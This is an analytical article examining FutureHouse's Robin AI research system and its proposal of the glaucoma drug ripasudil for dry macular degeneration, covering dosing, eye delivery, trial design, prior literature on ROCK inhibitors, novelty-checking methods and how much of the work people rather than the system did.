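Some doses on Robin's list look strange. Fingolimod is listed at 1 μM, but siponimod, a close relative, is listed at 10 mM, which is ten thousand times as much. Unless this is a misprint, the experiment can't have been a fair test of siponimod, because that much would probably either poison the cells or fail to dissolve.

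Ghareeb and colleagues acknowledge that ranking the two drugs would require testing them at other doses and with longer incubation. A dose series would also show whether ripasudil still works at a concentration that could plausibly reach the retina.

### Three hours of uptake and decades of disease

A light-sensing cell replaces its whole outer segment roughly every ten days. Over 50 years, an RPE cell clears about 1,800 outer segments for each of the dozens of light-sensing cells it serves. Robin's test covers three hours of this clearing, with the drug present for four hours. Cells often adapt to a drug that blocks an enzyme, for example by making more of the enzyme, so an effect at three hours may be gone after a month.

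Even a lasting increase in uptake might not help. In a dish, researchers can supply plenty of beads, but in the eye an RPE cell can take in only as much as the light-sensing cells shed. If it already clears each day's material by evening, a drug that speeds up uptake will only make it finish sooner. The drug would help cells that don't keep up with the material shed, and nobody knows how many patients have cells like that, or at what stage of the disease.

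Whatever the cell takes in, it then has to digest. Let $u$ be the amount of material that it takes in per hour and $k$ the fraction of its contents that it digests per hour. The amount of undigested material $W$ changes at the rate

$$\frac{dW}{dt}=u-kW$$

and settles at $W=u/k$. A cell that takes in 10 units an hour and digests 5% of its contents each hour will hold 200 units. If a drug raises uptake 1.89-fold, as in the published figure for ripasudil, and digestion stays at 5%, the cell will end up holding 378. RPE cells do fill up with undigested waste as they age. A drug that improved uptake alone could therefore move the rubbish from outside the cell to inside it, which might be worse.

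Schreiter and colleagues tested for this problem with ramoplanin. They gave cells outer segments for three hours, washed away the loose ones, and added the drug for another 21 hours to see whether the swallowed material disappeared. Material built up in comparison cells given chloroquine, which stops digestion, but not in those given ramoplanin. The same experiment with ripasudil would take about a day and provide far better evidence about clearance than the autophagy genes in Robin's RNA data.

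### Can an eye drop bring enough drug to the retina?

In glaucoma, ripasudil works at the front of the eye, where it lowers pressure by relaxing the tissue through which fluid drains. The RPE is at the back, behind the lens, the vitreous (the gel that fills the eye) and the rest of the retina. The review *Fibrotic Remodeling in Retinal Vascular Diseases* discusses ripasudil as a possible treatment for scarring, but describes effective and sustained delivery of such drugs to the back of the eye as a continuing difficulty.

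Ordinary glaucoma drops will not bring the vitreous to the 100 μM of ripasudil used in Robin's test. The drops contain 0.4% ripasudil, which is about 12 millimolar, so a 40-microlitre drop holds about 0.5 micromoles. The vitreous has a volume of about 4 millilitres, so reaching 100 μM would take 0.4 micromoles, or four-fifths of the drop. But tears and blood carry most of a drop away, and typically only a few per cent enters even the front of the eye.

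If a lower concentration is enough, less of the drop would have to reach the vitreous, 0.8% for 1 μM or 0.08% for 0.1 μM. Even these fractions would be hard to achieve, but drugs can also travel around the wall of the eye without filling the vitreous, so the retina might receive more than this calculation suggests.

Eye drops can reach the retina in at least some animals. NIH's *Peptide eye drops may help protect vision* describes drops that carried a protein fragment to the retinas of mice within an hour. Daily treatment slowed the loss of light-sensing cells in mice with an inherited retinal disease. But a person's eye is about 24 millimetres long, compared with about 3 for a mouse's. The time diffusion takes grows with the square of the distance, so a substance that reaches a mouse's retina in an hour could take 64 hours to reach a person's, and the body would clear most drugs long before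 that.

Doctors could inject the drug into the eye instead, and have already done so with fasudil, an older ROCK inhibitor. In a review for Optician, a British magazine for eye-care professionals, Rohit Narayan mentions case reports in which adding fasudil or ripasudil to the usual injections for diabetic swelling of the macula worked better than those injections alone. That is a different disease, and case reports are weak evidence. Small molecules also tend to leave the vitreous within hours, so a long-term treatment would probably need an implant that releases the drug slowly, and ripasudil would lose the convenience of an eye drop.

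### What ripasudil's use in glaucoma shows about safety

Japan approved ripasudil in 2014. Patients use it twice a day, usually with another drug or after another drug has failed to control their eye pressure. Narayan describes its safety as good. The most common side effect is mild redness, which appears within ten minutes of a drop and fades within two hours. Some patients also develop an allergic inflammation of the eyelids.

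This safety record is valuable because people can't tolerate many of the drugs that look promising in cell tests. But it covers only the amount of ripasudil that reaches the retina from glaucoma drops, which may be very little. A stronger formulation or an injection would expose the retina to more of the drug, and safety studies would have to cover that higher exposure.

Ripasudil could weaken the barrier formed by the RPE, so this is an obvious thing to check. The drug lowers eye pressure partly by loosening the tight junctions, the seals between neighbouring cells, in a drainage channel at the front of the eye. RPE cells depend on similar seals to keep fluid from the blood out of the retina. The effect might not be the same in the RPE, since Narayan also cites work in which ROCK inhibitors improved the seals in diabetic eyes. When Schreiter and colleagues assessed ramoplanin, they measured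 how well their RPE sheets resisted an electric current, a standard test of tightness. Robin's flow cytometry test used loose cells in suspension, so it couldn't measure this.

### From the laboratory to a trial

The cheapest next experiments would use mature RPE cells from several donors. Researchers could test how the cells' uptake of outer segments changes with the dose of ripasudil, whether the cells digest the segments, and whether the barrier they form stays intact. They could also give ordinary ripasudil drops to rabbits or pigs, whose eyes are much closer to human size than a mouse's, and measure how much of the drug reaches the RPE.

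An animal model of the disease is harder to find. *Generation of dual mouse models of retinal degeneration* explains that a chemical or bright light can damage the RPE quickly, but this doesn't reproduce the slow course of human disease, and no single mouse model fully does. Mice also lack a macula. A good result in mice would show that ripasudil can protect the retina from a particular injury, and a failure would not rule out a benefit in people.

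A clinical trial would need many patients because the disease progresses slowly and at different speeds in different people. In the advanced dry form, called geographic atrophy, patches of RPE and light-sensing cells die, and trials measure how fast the patches grow. If growth varies between patients with a standard deviation $\sigma$, and the drug reduces the average by $\delta$, the number of people needed in each group is about

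$$n=\frac{2(1.96+0.84)^2\sigma^2}{\delta^2}$$

for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% threshold. Suppose that the patches grow by 2 square millimetres a year on average, with a standard deviation of 1.3, and that the drug slows this by 20%. Then $\delta$ is 0.4 and each group needs about 166 people, before allowing for dropouts. A 10% effect would need four times as many. Trials in earlier disease, where a drug for phagocytosis might make more sense, could take longer still because there are no patches to measure yet.

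Ripasudil has been used for glaucoma in Japan since 2014, and some of those patients must also have dry macular degeneration. Researchers could use their records to check whether the macular degeneration progressed more slowly than in patients on other glaucoma drops. This comparison would be fairly quick and inexpensive, but imperfect because doctors don't choose drugs at random.

FutureHouse's May 2026 update mentioned no animal study or trial. Other groups have studied ripasudil for different retinal problems. *RPE With ROCK-Mediated Epithelial-Mesenchymal Transition as a Key Contributor of Subretinal Fibrosis* found that ripasudil suppressed genes that help RPE cells turn into scar-forming cells, a process that contributes to late damage in macular degeneration. A 2025 preprint, *The human-specific RPGR isoform RPGR s14/15*, proposed the drug for an inherited disease of the light-sensing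 cells. Neither paper replicates Robin's finding, but both give more reason to measure how much ripasudil can reach the retina.

### How it compares with other treatments

Retina Today's *Retina Pipeline 2026* (2026) lists more than 60 approved and experimental treatments for dry macular degeneration. Nearly half act on complement, a part of the immune system that marks cells for destruction. The list includes no ROCK inhibitor and no category for drugs that increase phagocytosis.

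The US Food and Drug Administration has approved two of the complement drugs, pegcetacoplan and avacincaptad pegol, for geographic atrophy. In their large trials, the patches grew roughly 14% to 22% more slowly over one to two years than in eyes that received a sham treatment. *Human retinal organoid model of disease-relevant photoreceptor cell death* describes current treatments as only modestly delaying the disease. Patients' scores on eye charts did not improve in these trials, and European regulators refused pegcetacoplan because slower growth had not brought a meaningful benefit to patients. Ripasudil would also have to show such a benefit, and faster uptake in a dish is much less direct evidence of an effect on eyesight than slower patch growth is.

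| Treatment | How patients receive it | What it is meant to do | Stage in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pegcetacoplan, avacincaptad pegol | injections into the eye | block complement | approved in the US |
| Valeda | sessions of red and near-infrared light | support the cells' energy supply | cleared in the US |
| Tinlarebant | tablets | reduce toxic by-products of vitamin A | pivotal trial |
| Elamipretide | injections under the skin | protect the cells' energy supply | pivotal trial |
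| PRIMA | implant under the retina | replace lost light-sensing cells | phase 3 results |
| OCU410 | gene therapy under the retina | adjust several disease processes | phase 2 |
| RPESC-RPE-4W | cells placed under the retina | replace lost RPE | first trial in people |
| Ripasudil | eye drops, as proposed | increase uptake by RPE | cell culture |

The most striking recent result comes from PRIMA, a light-sensitive chip that works with a camera mounted on glasses. In the PRIMAvera trial, 26 of the 32 people examined after a year could read noticeably smaller letters than before. The chip restores some sight to people who have already lost their central vision, so it would not compete with a drug meant to prevent that loss. *Retina research could potentially bring new AMD treatment options* (Shen and Vernyi, 2026) lists PRIMAvera and ArMaDa, the trial of OCU410, among the notable studies at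 the American Academy of Ophthalmology's 2026 meeting.

Two of the other approaches come closer to Robin's idea. Tinlarebant makes the waste less toxic, so it doesn't depend on whether RPE cells can digest more of it. Luxa's RPESC-RPE-4W replaces the cells that clear the waste. Its first trial has three groups of six patients, who receive 50,000, 150,000 or 250,000 cells in one eye, according to Eyes On Eyecare's *Luxa Biotechnology releases FIH data on RPE cell therapy for dry AMD* (2025). The trial mainly tests safety. If transplanted RPE protects the nearby light-sensing cells, that would show that working RPE is valuable, but not that phagocytosis is the reason, because healthy RPE does many other things for those cells.

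Ghareeb and colleagues reasonably argue that ripasudil's safety record and its approval for use in the eye could speed up development considerably. Manufacturers already know how to make the drops, so a small trial could begin sooner than one for a new molecule. White was more confident when he told Tran that the discovery "will be helpful for patients at the end of the pipeline", but nobody can know that from cultured cells.

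The case for an eye drop is strongest in people whose disease is still mild. The approved injections are for geographic atrophy, when part of the retina has already died, and few people with good sight would accept eye injections every month or two to prevent a loss that may never come. A safe drop could be worth using for a much smaller benefit. But these patients would have to take it for years, so even redness and sore eyelids would matter more than they do for someone with glaucoma who is already losing sight.

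## Had anyone proposed these treatments before?

Nobody seems to have published Robin's exact proposal before 2025, but other researchers had already published nearly every part of it. Ghareeb and colleagues are most careful in the preprint's discussion, where they accept that others had suggested ROCK inhibitors for wet macular degeneration and claim that Robin was the first to propose them for the dry form on the basis of their effect on phagocytosis. In the abstract, they wrote more broadly that ripasudil "has never previously been proposed" for dry macular degeneration. FutureHouse later went further, telling Tran that, to its knowledge, no other group had proposed any ROCK inhibitor for the dry form.

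Robin's proposal combines a target (phagocytosis by RPE cells), a class of drug (ROCK inhibitors), a particular drug (ripasudil) and a reason why the drug should help patients with this disease. Claims that the proposal is new need separate checks, because one earlier paper could refute the broadest claim without refuting the narrowest.

### The target was already known

In 2023, Si, Zheng and Zhao reported in *The Role of Retinal Pigment Epithelial Cells in Age-Related Macular Degeneration* that other researchers had already proposed treating the disease through RPE phagocytosis. They discussed two possible drug targets: RPE65, an enzyme that helps renew the eye's light-sensitive pigment, and CD36, a receptor that helps RPE cells recognise what to take up. But they preferred to target autophagy because they considered it more efficient at clearing waste and less likely to cause inflammation.

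Ghareeb and colleagues also cite a 2018 paper by George Inana and colleagues. Its title reports that cells from human umbilical tissue rescued RPE phagocytosis. So Robin chose a reasonable target, but specialists were already pursuing it.

### ROCK inhibitors and phagocytosis

The most important precedent is Mao and Finnemann's *Acute RhoA/Rho Kinase Inhibition Is Sufficient to Restore Phagocytic Capacity* (2021). They studied rats without MERTK, the receptor that RPE cells need to swallow outer segments. In normal rats, the activity of Rho, which switches ROCK on, dips shortly after the lights come on, when the RPE takes up most of the outer segments it swallows each day. This dip doesn't occur in rats without MERTK, so they tested whether blocking ROCK could compensate for the missing receptor.

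They gave outer segments from pigs' eyes to RPE cells from these rats, with or without Y-27632. The drug raised the share of attached segments with an actin cup beneath them from 9% to 80%, and the cells took in 2.6 times as much material. In normal cells deprived of the protein that activates MERTK, the drug increased uptake about sixfold. It also worked in pieces of freshly dissected rat eye, where the RPE took in outer segments left behind by the animal's own retina.

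Mao and Finnemann tried two other ROCK inhibitors, and both had a similar effect. One, H-1152, is almost the same molecule as ripasudil, with a methyl group where ripasudil has a fluorine atom. It worked at 5 micromolar, a twentieth of the ripasudil concentration in Robin's test. Mao and Finnemann pointed out that people already use ROCK inhibitors long term for eye disease. They suggested developing them, possibly as eye drops, for the inherited blindness that MERTK mutations cause, but did not mention macular degeneration.

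The 2021 results are a reason to test Y-27632 on cells from people with dry macular degeneration, but also a reason to doubt that it would have much effect. When normal cells had the protein that activates MERTK, adding the drug made no difference to how many cups they formed, and most people with macular degeneration presumably have a working *MERTK* gene.

*Rho-Associated Protein Kinase Inhibitor Treatment Promotes Proliferation and Phagocytosis* describes a test much like Robin's, in which Y-27632 made cells from the eye's drainage tissue take up more fluorescent beads.

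It is less clear which paper gave Robin the idea. Ghareeb and colleagues traced it to a single paper on donor RPE cells, but they cite, probably by mistake, the 2023 review by Si, Zheng and Zhao, which mentions neither ROCK nor Y-27632. The real source may be a study by Müller and colleagues, which *Laminin-defined mechanical status modulates retinal pigment epithelium phagocytosis* cites for the finding that stress fibres, thick bundles of actin, impair phagocytosis in RPE grown from stem cells. Whichever paper it was, Ghareeb and colleagues say it had already connected Y-27632 with better phagocytosis in human RPE. That left Robin to connect the finding with a disease in which phagocytosis is weak.

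Information scientists call this kind of step literature-based discovery. In the classic example, from 1986, Don Swanson connected papers reporting that fish oil makes blood less viscous with others reporting unusually viscous blood in people with Raynaud's syndrome, which cuts off circulation to the fingers. He proposed fish oil as a treatment. The two groups of papers hardly cited each other, so a specialist in one could easily have missed the other. Robin connected more closely related research, because both halves of its idea came from work on the same layer of cells.

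### ROCK inhibitors and macular degeneration

Much of the earlier work on ROCK inhibitors in macular degeneration concerns the wet form. In a 2015 animal study that the preprint cites, a ROCK inhibitor called AMA0428 reduced the growth and leakage of new blood vessels. Ghareeb, an ophthalmologist, told Tran that the wet and dry forms begin with similar changes in the RPE but have different genetic risk factors and diverge as they advance. These differences are a fair reason not to count a drug for leaking vessels as a precedent for one that helps cells clear waste.

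Several other proposals involve the RPE itself. Kamao, Miki and Kiryu (2019), in *ROCK Inhibitor-Induced Promotion of Retinal Pigment Epithelial Cell Motility during Wound Healing*, found that Y-27632 helped RPE cells close a gap in a cell sheet, and hoped it could treat patients whose RPE had torn. *Transient rho-associated coiled-coil containing kinase (ROCK) inhibition on human retinal pigment epithelium* describes Y-27632 as a way to keep laboratory-grown RPE cells alive during storage and transport, before they are transplanted as the treatment.

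Gao, Li and colleagues (2020) had already tested ripasudil on ARPE-19 cells, the cell line used in the Robin study, in *Ripasudil alleviated the inflammation of RPE cells*. They provoked inflammation with a fragment of bacterial cell wall and found that ripasudil lowered the inflammatory signals and kept more cells alive. They wrote that such inflammation can lead to macular degeneration, and presented their results as a new approach to the eye diseases it causes. They did not single out the dry form or measure phagocytosis. The paper's abstract and results disagree about whether ripasudil raises or lowers miR-136-5p, the small RNA that is supposed to explain the effect. This makes the paper weaker evidence that ripasudil works, but it is still a precedent for Robin's proposal.

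The closest match appeared six months before the Robin preprint. In *Thrombospondin 1 Mediates Autophagy Upon Inhibition of the Rho-Associated Protein Kinase Inhibitor*, Catral, Tse and colleagues (2024) treated ARPE-19 cells with Y-39983, a more potent relative of Y-27632. After 48 hours the cells had 56% more of the compartments where autophagy takes place, and five autophagy genes were more active. Catral and colleagues named ROCK as a possible target for treating macular degeneration and noted that approved glaucoma drugs might have the same effect.

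They didn't specify which form of the disease they meant, but they warned that the drug could increase the risk of the wet form because it lowers thrombospondin-1, a protein that restrains blood vessel growth. That warning makes most sense if they meant patients with the dry form, so the broadest version of FutureHouse's claim is hard to defend.

Catral and colleagues' results also anticipate part of Robin's RNA experiment, in which Y-27632 changed the activity of autophagy genes in the same cell line. Their study gives no precedent for the *ABCA1* result. ABCA1 was not among the 33 proteins they listed as changing in amount, although their method can miss proteins embedded in membranes, as ABCA1 is.

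| Work | ROCK inhibitor | Effect studied | Disease in view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kamao, Miki and Kiryu | Y-27632 | closing gaps in the RPE | macular degeneration with a torn RPE |
| Gao and colleagues | ripasudil | less inflammation | eye diseases including macular degeneration |
| Mao and Finnemann | Y-27632, H-1152, HA-1100 | uptake of outer segments | inherited blindness from *MERTK* mutations |
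| Catral and colleagues | Y-39983 | more autophagy | macular degeneration, apparently dry |
| Ghareeb and colleagues | Y-27632, ripasudil | uptake of beads | dry macular degeneration |

None of the earlier works in the table combines a ROCK inhibitor, phagocytosis and dry macular degeneration, so the narrow claim holds. The claim about ripasudil also holds, but only because Gao and colleagues didn't name the dry form.

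An earlier proposal could also appear in a patent. Companies' patents often list dozens of diseases that a new class of drugs might treat, sometimes without experiments to support most of them. Ghareeb and colleagues cite no patents, and the sources they list for Robin's literature agents are papers, clinical trial reports and the Open Targets database. A patent that listed dry macular degeneration among many other uses could undermine a claim to have proposed the treatment first, though it would take little scientific credit from anyone who later tested the idea.

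### Was the idea obvious?

When people on Twitter called the idea obvious in retrospect, White told Tran that this was great, because "it means that people believe it and it's possible". But people can find an idea believable because they have seen most of it before. Konrad Kording, a neuroscientist at the University of Pennsylvania who was not involved, said that the preprint had prompted him to search online for earlier proposals by people. He thought the system's value depends on whether there were any. He also thought FutureHouse would readily admit that anyone in the field would have seen the hypothesis as meaningful.

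FutureHouse maintained that it would have been very difficult to arrive at the hypothesis without its agents, but accepted that the result was not yet a "move 37". The phrase refers to a move that helped DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in their 2016 match. The move was so unusual that commentators at first took it for a mistake.

An unpublished idea may still be obvious to specialists, who may have thought of it but had no data worth reporting. It is hard to tell afterwards whether they had, because almost any sensible idea looks easy once someone has explained it. A fairer test than judging in hindsight would be to ask retinal biologists who had not seen the preprint which drugs might increase RPE phagocytosis, and count how many named a ROCK inhibitor.

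Finnemann, who later became a co-author of the *Nature* paper, could have named one, since her laboratory had published the effect in 2021. A specialist who had already settled on phagocytosis probably wouldn't have found the next step very difficult. But nobody published the connection to dry macular degeneration for nearly four years, so Robin may have reached the idea sooner than people eventually would have.

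### KL001

The same test gives a different result for KL001, the compound that acts on the cell's internal clock. The target is again phagocytosis, which is well known to follow a daily rhythm. But Hirota and colleagues, who described KL001 in 2012, were interested in it for diabetes because it reduced glucose production in liver cells. Using it to increase the uptake of outer segments is a much larger step than moving a ROCK inhibitor from one retinal disease to another. None of the earlier papers in the table mentions KL001, though a proper check would also have to cover research on biological clocks.

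Mao and Finnemann's findings in rats suggest one way the two ideas could be related. Rho activity in normal RPE was 28% lower half an hour after the lights came on than it had been an hour before. If the cell's clock controls this dip, KL001 might affect the same pathway that ROCK inhibitors block. But the rats lived in a regular cycle of light and dark, so the light itself could have caused the dip.

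KL001 therefore appears to be a more original proposal than ripasudil, but there is less evidence that it would be useful. This trade-off is common, because convincing evidence for a proposal usually comes from earlier work on something similar.

### Robin's lists for ten other diseases

Ghareeb and colleagues had Robin propose ten candidates for each of ten other diseases to show that it could be useful beyond the retina. They report no laboratory tests of these candidates, but the lists show what Robin produces when nobody has picked out its best result.

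At least five of the hundred entries were drugs that regulators had already approved for the disease they were listed under. Netarsudil, first on the glaucoma list, was approved in the United States in 2017, and ripasudil was third on that list. Resmetirom, first on the list for non-alcoholic steatohepatitis, a severe form of fatty liver disease, received US approval in 2024. India had approved saroglitazar, third on the same list, for that disease in 2020. Omaveloxolone, second on the list for Friedreich's ataxia, an inherited disease of the nerves and heart, has had US approval for it since 2023.

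Many of the other entries were hardly new either. Companies had already tested all ten fatty liver candidates in people with the disease. The list for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring disease of the lungs, begins with pamrevlumab, which had failed in a large trial in 2023.

These results conflict with the prompt's instruction to propose drugs that nobody has tested against the disease, but they are unsurprising because the judge ranks evidence first and novelty last. Approved drugs have the strongest evidence, and the published prompts contain no rule for removing a candidate when Falcon finds that someone has already used it for the disease.

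Two of the lists, those for Friedreich's ataxia and for sarcopenia (the loss of muscle with age), also include the same compound twice, as SS-31 and as elamipretide. The two names are fifth and sixth in the ataxia list, but fourth and eighth in the sarcopenia list. If the numbers reflect the judge's ranking, the same molecule ranked four places higher for sarcopenia under one name than under the other. Converting every name to a standard chemical identifier before the ranking would prevent such duplicates.

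Some compounds recur across Robin's lists for different diseases. Five of the ten glaucoma candidates are ROCK inhibitors, as are three of the ten for Charcot-Marie-Tooth disease, an inherited nerve disorder. Seven of the 21 compounds in the macular degeneration experiments also appear in at least one of the other lists. Drugs that affect basic processes in the cell may well be relevant to many diseases. But the language model may also tend to suggest certain compounds whatever the disease. In that case, its choice of a ROCK inhibitor for the retina would be less impressive than it looks on its own.

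The list for chronic kidney disease is more original, with several research chemicals that are far from approval. But it is not necessarily more varied, because all ten candidates act on the inflammasome, a group of proteins that triggers inflammation, or on closely connected steps.

### Can AI systems judge novelty?

Many AI research systems have a separate step that checks each new idea against published work. *Do AI Scientists Know What's New?* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested seven such checks and placed Robin among the systems that instead rank ideas against each other. A ranking can show that one proposal looks more original than another even if both have already been published.

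The researchers tested novelty checks on 95 recent AI papers disguised as new proposals, which a good check should reject. The hardest cases started from a different theory and left out the exact numbers. The researchers also collected 400 AI-generated ideas that matched research published later, which a good check should keep. The checks that rejected the most disguised papers also tended to reject the most good ideas. Making a check stricter may therefore discard proposals that a discovery system is meant to find.

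Liu and colleagues' own method, ClaimNov, splits a proposal into separate claims and looks for earlier work on each. This suits a case like Robin's, where the target was old and the combination was new. A language model scores how fully each earlier claim covers the new one, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for complete coverage. With the scores $e_1, e_2, \ldots, e_k$ in descending order, the overall coverage is

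$$a=\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{k}0.5^{\,i-1}e_i}{\sum_{i=1}^{k}0.5^{\,i-1}}$$

and the claim's novelty is $1-a$. Each match counts half as much as the one before it. Suppose that one of ten earlier claims covers the new claim completely and the other nine are unrelated. Coverage is then about 0.5, and so is novelty, even though somebody has already published the whole idea. The score alone would be a poor way to decide who was first. ClaimNov therefore passes the individual matches to a stronger model, which makes the final decision.

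ClaimNov rejected 367 of 380 disguised proposals and only 1.5% of the ideas that researchers later published. When Liu and colleagues inserted one existing contribution into each of 100 otherwise new proposals, ClaimNov kept 91 and the best existing check kept 76.

These tests used AI research, and the formula that combines the scores for individual claims into one for the whole proposal uses weights chosen for that field. The tests also made the search easy, because the check received each disguised proposal's original paper in a pool with at most 19 others, whereas a real system has to find it among millions. If given Catral and colleagues' paper, a good check would probably detect the overlap with Robin's proposal. But a search for phagocytosis and dry macular degeneration might well rank that paper low, because its experiments are about autophagy and it doesn't name the dry form.

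## How much of the work did people do?

People did all the physical work in the dry macular degeneration study and made many of the decisions around it. Robin supplied the main ideas and most of the analysis. Rodriques and colleagues claimed more for Robin in their 2025 announcement, writing that it had autonomously generated all the hypotheses, experiment choices, data analyses and main figures, and that "the intellectual framework was entirely AI-driven" even though people carried out the experiments.

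The preprint's account of the methods allows a fairly detailed check of that claim.

| Task | Robin's part | People's part |
|---|---|---|
| Disease | none | chose it |
| Mechanism and laboratory test | proposed ten, ranked them | wrote the prompts |
| Material for the cells to swallow | suggested outer segments | used beads instead |
| Cells | suggested patients' cells or ARPE-19 | used ARPE-19 |
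| First-round drugs | proposed thirty, ranked them | took the top five |
| Second-round drugs | proposed a new list | tested ten from it |
| Doses | none | looked them up, took the highest |
| Protocol | wrote an outline | worked out the steps |
| Bench work | none | did all of it |
| Follow-up experiment | proposed RNA sequencing | ran it |
| Sorting and aligning the RNA reads | none | did all of it |
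| Data analysis | wrote and ran the code | wrote the prompts, repeated the analysis |
| Data plots | produced them | reformatted them |
| Manuscript | supplied hypotheses and results | wrote it |
| When to stop | none | decided |

The claim is strongest on where the ideas came from. Nothing in the preprint suggests that a person thought of phagocytosis, Y-27632, ripasudil or the sequencing experiment before Robin proposed them, and most people would consider these the ideas behind the study. But "entirely" is wrong, because Robin designed an experiment with outer segments and the laboratory ran one with beads, so at least one of the "experiment choices" was not Robin's. The choice of what to give the cells to swallow is part of the intellectual design because it affects what a positive result means.

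Ghareeb and colleagues used the word "semi-autonomous" in the preprint, which fits the table much better. Scripps AI Enablement also rates Robin semi-autonomous in its guide, noting the checkpoints and the human-run experiments. The newsletter article *Put the Lab in the Loop* describes Robin as working "nearly autonomously", with people needed only to name the disease and run the experiments. But it also describes people reviewing the list of drugs, choosing the type of analysis and judging when a candidate is good enough.

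The promise in Nature Asia's 2026 press release that a scientist would always be in the loop could cover anything from naming a disease and approving a drug a month later to redesigning every experiment. FutureHouse also plans to reduce the human share of the work. Ghareeb and colleagues want future versions of Robin to write protocols that a laboratory can follow with minimal translation.

### Which human choices could have changed the result?

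The switch to beads is the clearest case, because a drug that helps cells recognise outer segments might not help them take up beads. The scientists may have made other changes too. The dean of computing technologies at RMIT University in Australia reports, in an article that Stuff republished from The Conversation, that they overrode several of Robin's suggestions for the experiments. The choice of ARPE-19 cells is harder to classify, because the preprint lists them as one of Robin's two options.

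Ripasudil might also not have come first if the doses had been chosen by a more cautious rule than taking the highest published concentration.

Taking the top five drugs looks mechanical, but the number mattered. Ghareeb and colleagues list Y-27632 fourth. If that is its position in the ranking, a laboratory with room for only three drugs would have tested no ROCK inhibitor in the first round, and Robin would have had no reason to look for a better one in the second. (The announcement has ten drugs in the first round, in which case the cut-off was less tight.)

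Less is known about how people chose the drugs for the second round. The researchers tested ten of Robin's new candidates, but the preprint doesn't specify whether these were the top ten or give ripasudil's rank. Robin deserves the credit for the choice if ripasudil was near the top, but if someone picked it from further down because doctors already use it in the eye, that person made an important decision. The team had the knowledge to make that decision because Ghareeb is an ophthalmologist.

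People may have made a similar choice after the first round, picking from several follow-up experiments that Robin suggested. A figure caption in the preprint refers to follow-up "assays" in the plural, while the text mentions only RNA sequencing.

People ended the search when Finch's analysis had just given a 7.5-fold increase for ripasudil, which made stopping seem reasonable. The later figure of 1.89-fold would have made a third round easy to justify. An error in the analysis could therefore have influenced their decision.

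People also decided which number to publish most prominently. White told Tran that human scientists wrote the manuscript, so the prominence of the 7.5 figure is hard to attribute to Robin. The human reanalysis was the study's most useful check, but it had little effect on how the preprint presented the drug.

Other human tasks were more routine. Growing cells, pipetting drugs and running the flow cytometer take skill, but two competent people following the same protocol should get similar results. Reformatting Finch's plots for publication presumably changed only their appearance.

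Aligning the RNA reads was also routine. A sequencing machine reads fragments from many samples together, so someone first has to sort the fragments by sample. The researchers then used a program called HISAT2 to find where each fragment belongs in the human genome, and another called featureCounts to count the fragments for each gene. These are standard tools, and matching errors would usually affect treated and untreated samples alike, so different software would be unlikely to create or remove a threefold change in *ABCA1*. The researchers don't explain why a person did this step when Finch can write the kind of script they used.

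The choice of disease limited how impressive the study could be, though it didn't bias the test of Robin. Robin prioritises quick tests in cultured cells, and macular degeneration happens to suit them. A disease that is difficult to reproduce in such cells would have been a harder trial of the system.

### Two and a half months

Robin went from first idea to submitted paper in two and a half months, which is fast for biology. That time covers building the workflow, running three sets of experiments and writing the paper, but not the years of work on the agents that Robin links together.

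It is difficult to tell how much of the speed came from Robin. No second team attempted the same project without it, and a small group that owns its laboratory and needs no outside approval can move quickly anyway. There were also some steps that software could not shorten. The ARPE-19 cells sat for seven days after filling their wells, so three consecutive experiments would involve three weeks of waiting, plus the time the cells took to grow.

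### What the larger saving counts

The published paper gives a larger estimate of the time saved. According to a passage quoted in Clinical Laboratory International, Robin cuts the "cognitive labour" of one discovery cycle from an estimated 872–937 human hours to less than two hours. Dividing the lower estimate by two gives a reduction of at least 436-fold.

"Cognitive labour" means reading, forming hypotheses and analysing data. It leaves out the bench work, which Robin doesn't do. The comparison also sets Robin's running time against estimated hours of human effort, and nobody timed a person doing the job.

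Reading accounts for most of the estimated human hours. ITIF reports that Robin analysed 551 papers in about 30 minutes, compared with an estimated 540 hours by hand, or 59 minutes per paper. That is reasonable for a careful reading of a difficult paper, but FutureHouse's own developers, including Rodriques and Hinks, assumed that an expert needs only 15 minutes to read a full paper when they estimated the time saved by Kosmos, a later system. At that rate, 551 papers would take 138 hours. The total for the cycle would fall to between 470 and 535 hours, and the minimum saving would fall from 436-fold to 235-fold.

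Even 138 hours may be too high an estimate, because an expert wouldn't read all 551 papers. Someone who has worked on the retina for twenty years already knows much of this literature and can discard a paper after reading its abstract. Robin's literature agents don't read every paper in full either. The estimate compares Robin with a person who copies its method, but it would be more useful to compare Robin with a specialist who produces an equally good list of drugs by reading less.

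The two hours should also include the human time that Robin requires. Experts had to write Finch's prompts, review the ranked drugs and check the analyses. If this took only two hours per cycle, the saving on the published estimate would drop to 218-fold. With 20 hours of human work, it would be about 40-fold. Even these lower figures would mean that Robin makes the reading and analysis much faster. But the saving depends far more on how long people spend supervising Robin than on whether it runs for one hour or two.

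At 174 working hours a month, the figure used for Kosmos, 872 hours is about five months of one person's time. The claim is therefore that Robin might save a researcher up to five months of desk work per cycle.

### What this shortens in drug development

Saving five months matters a great deal in a project that lasts six months and very little in one that lasts ten years. Blekhman, in *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)*, makes this argument with Amdahl's law, a rule from computing. If a task takes up a fraction $p$ of a project and becomes $s$ times faster, the new duration as a fraction of the old one is

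$$\frac{T_{\text{new}}}{T_{\text{old}}}=(1-p)+\frac{p}{s}$$

In Blekhman's example, reading and forming hypotheses take up 5% of a project's time, so doing them 100 times faster saves just under 5% of the total. Blekhman thinks the real delays are the 12 to 18 months it takes to get a grant, the many months to breed mice with the right genes, the years to recruit patients, and the long waits for ethical approval, legal agreements and peer review.

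The 5% is an illustration, not a measurement, and it is too low for a study like Robin's. If one cycle involves five months of desk work and a month at the bench, removing nearly all the desk work makes the cycle about six times faster. But developing a drug takes more than a decade, according to *Put the Lab in the Loop*, and five months is only about 4% of ten years. Several cycles would save more time, but only at the beginning, before any patient receives the drug.

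ITIF is more hopeful about this early period. It cites a projection by the Boston Consulting Group and the Wellcome Trust that AI could cut the time and cost of discovery and preclinical work by 25% to 50%. It also cites a study of AI-focused drug companies in which 5 of the 15 AI-assisted candidates that entered clinical trials did so in under four years, against a historical average of five to six. This second comparison is weaker than it looks, because it sets the fastest third of the AI-assisted candidates against the historical average, and some conventional drugs must also have taken less than four years.

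Robin's candidates still have to go through clinical trials, as ITIF points out, and none of this shortens those trials. Ripasudil may get a head start because it is already used in glaucoma, but it would get the same head start if a person had suggested it.

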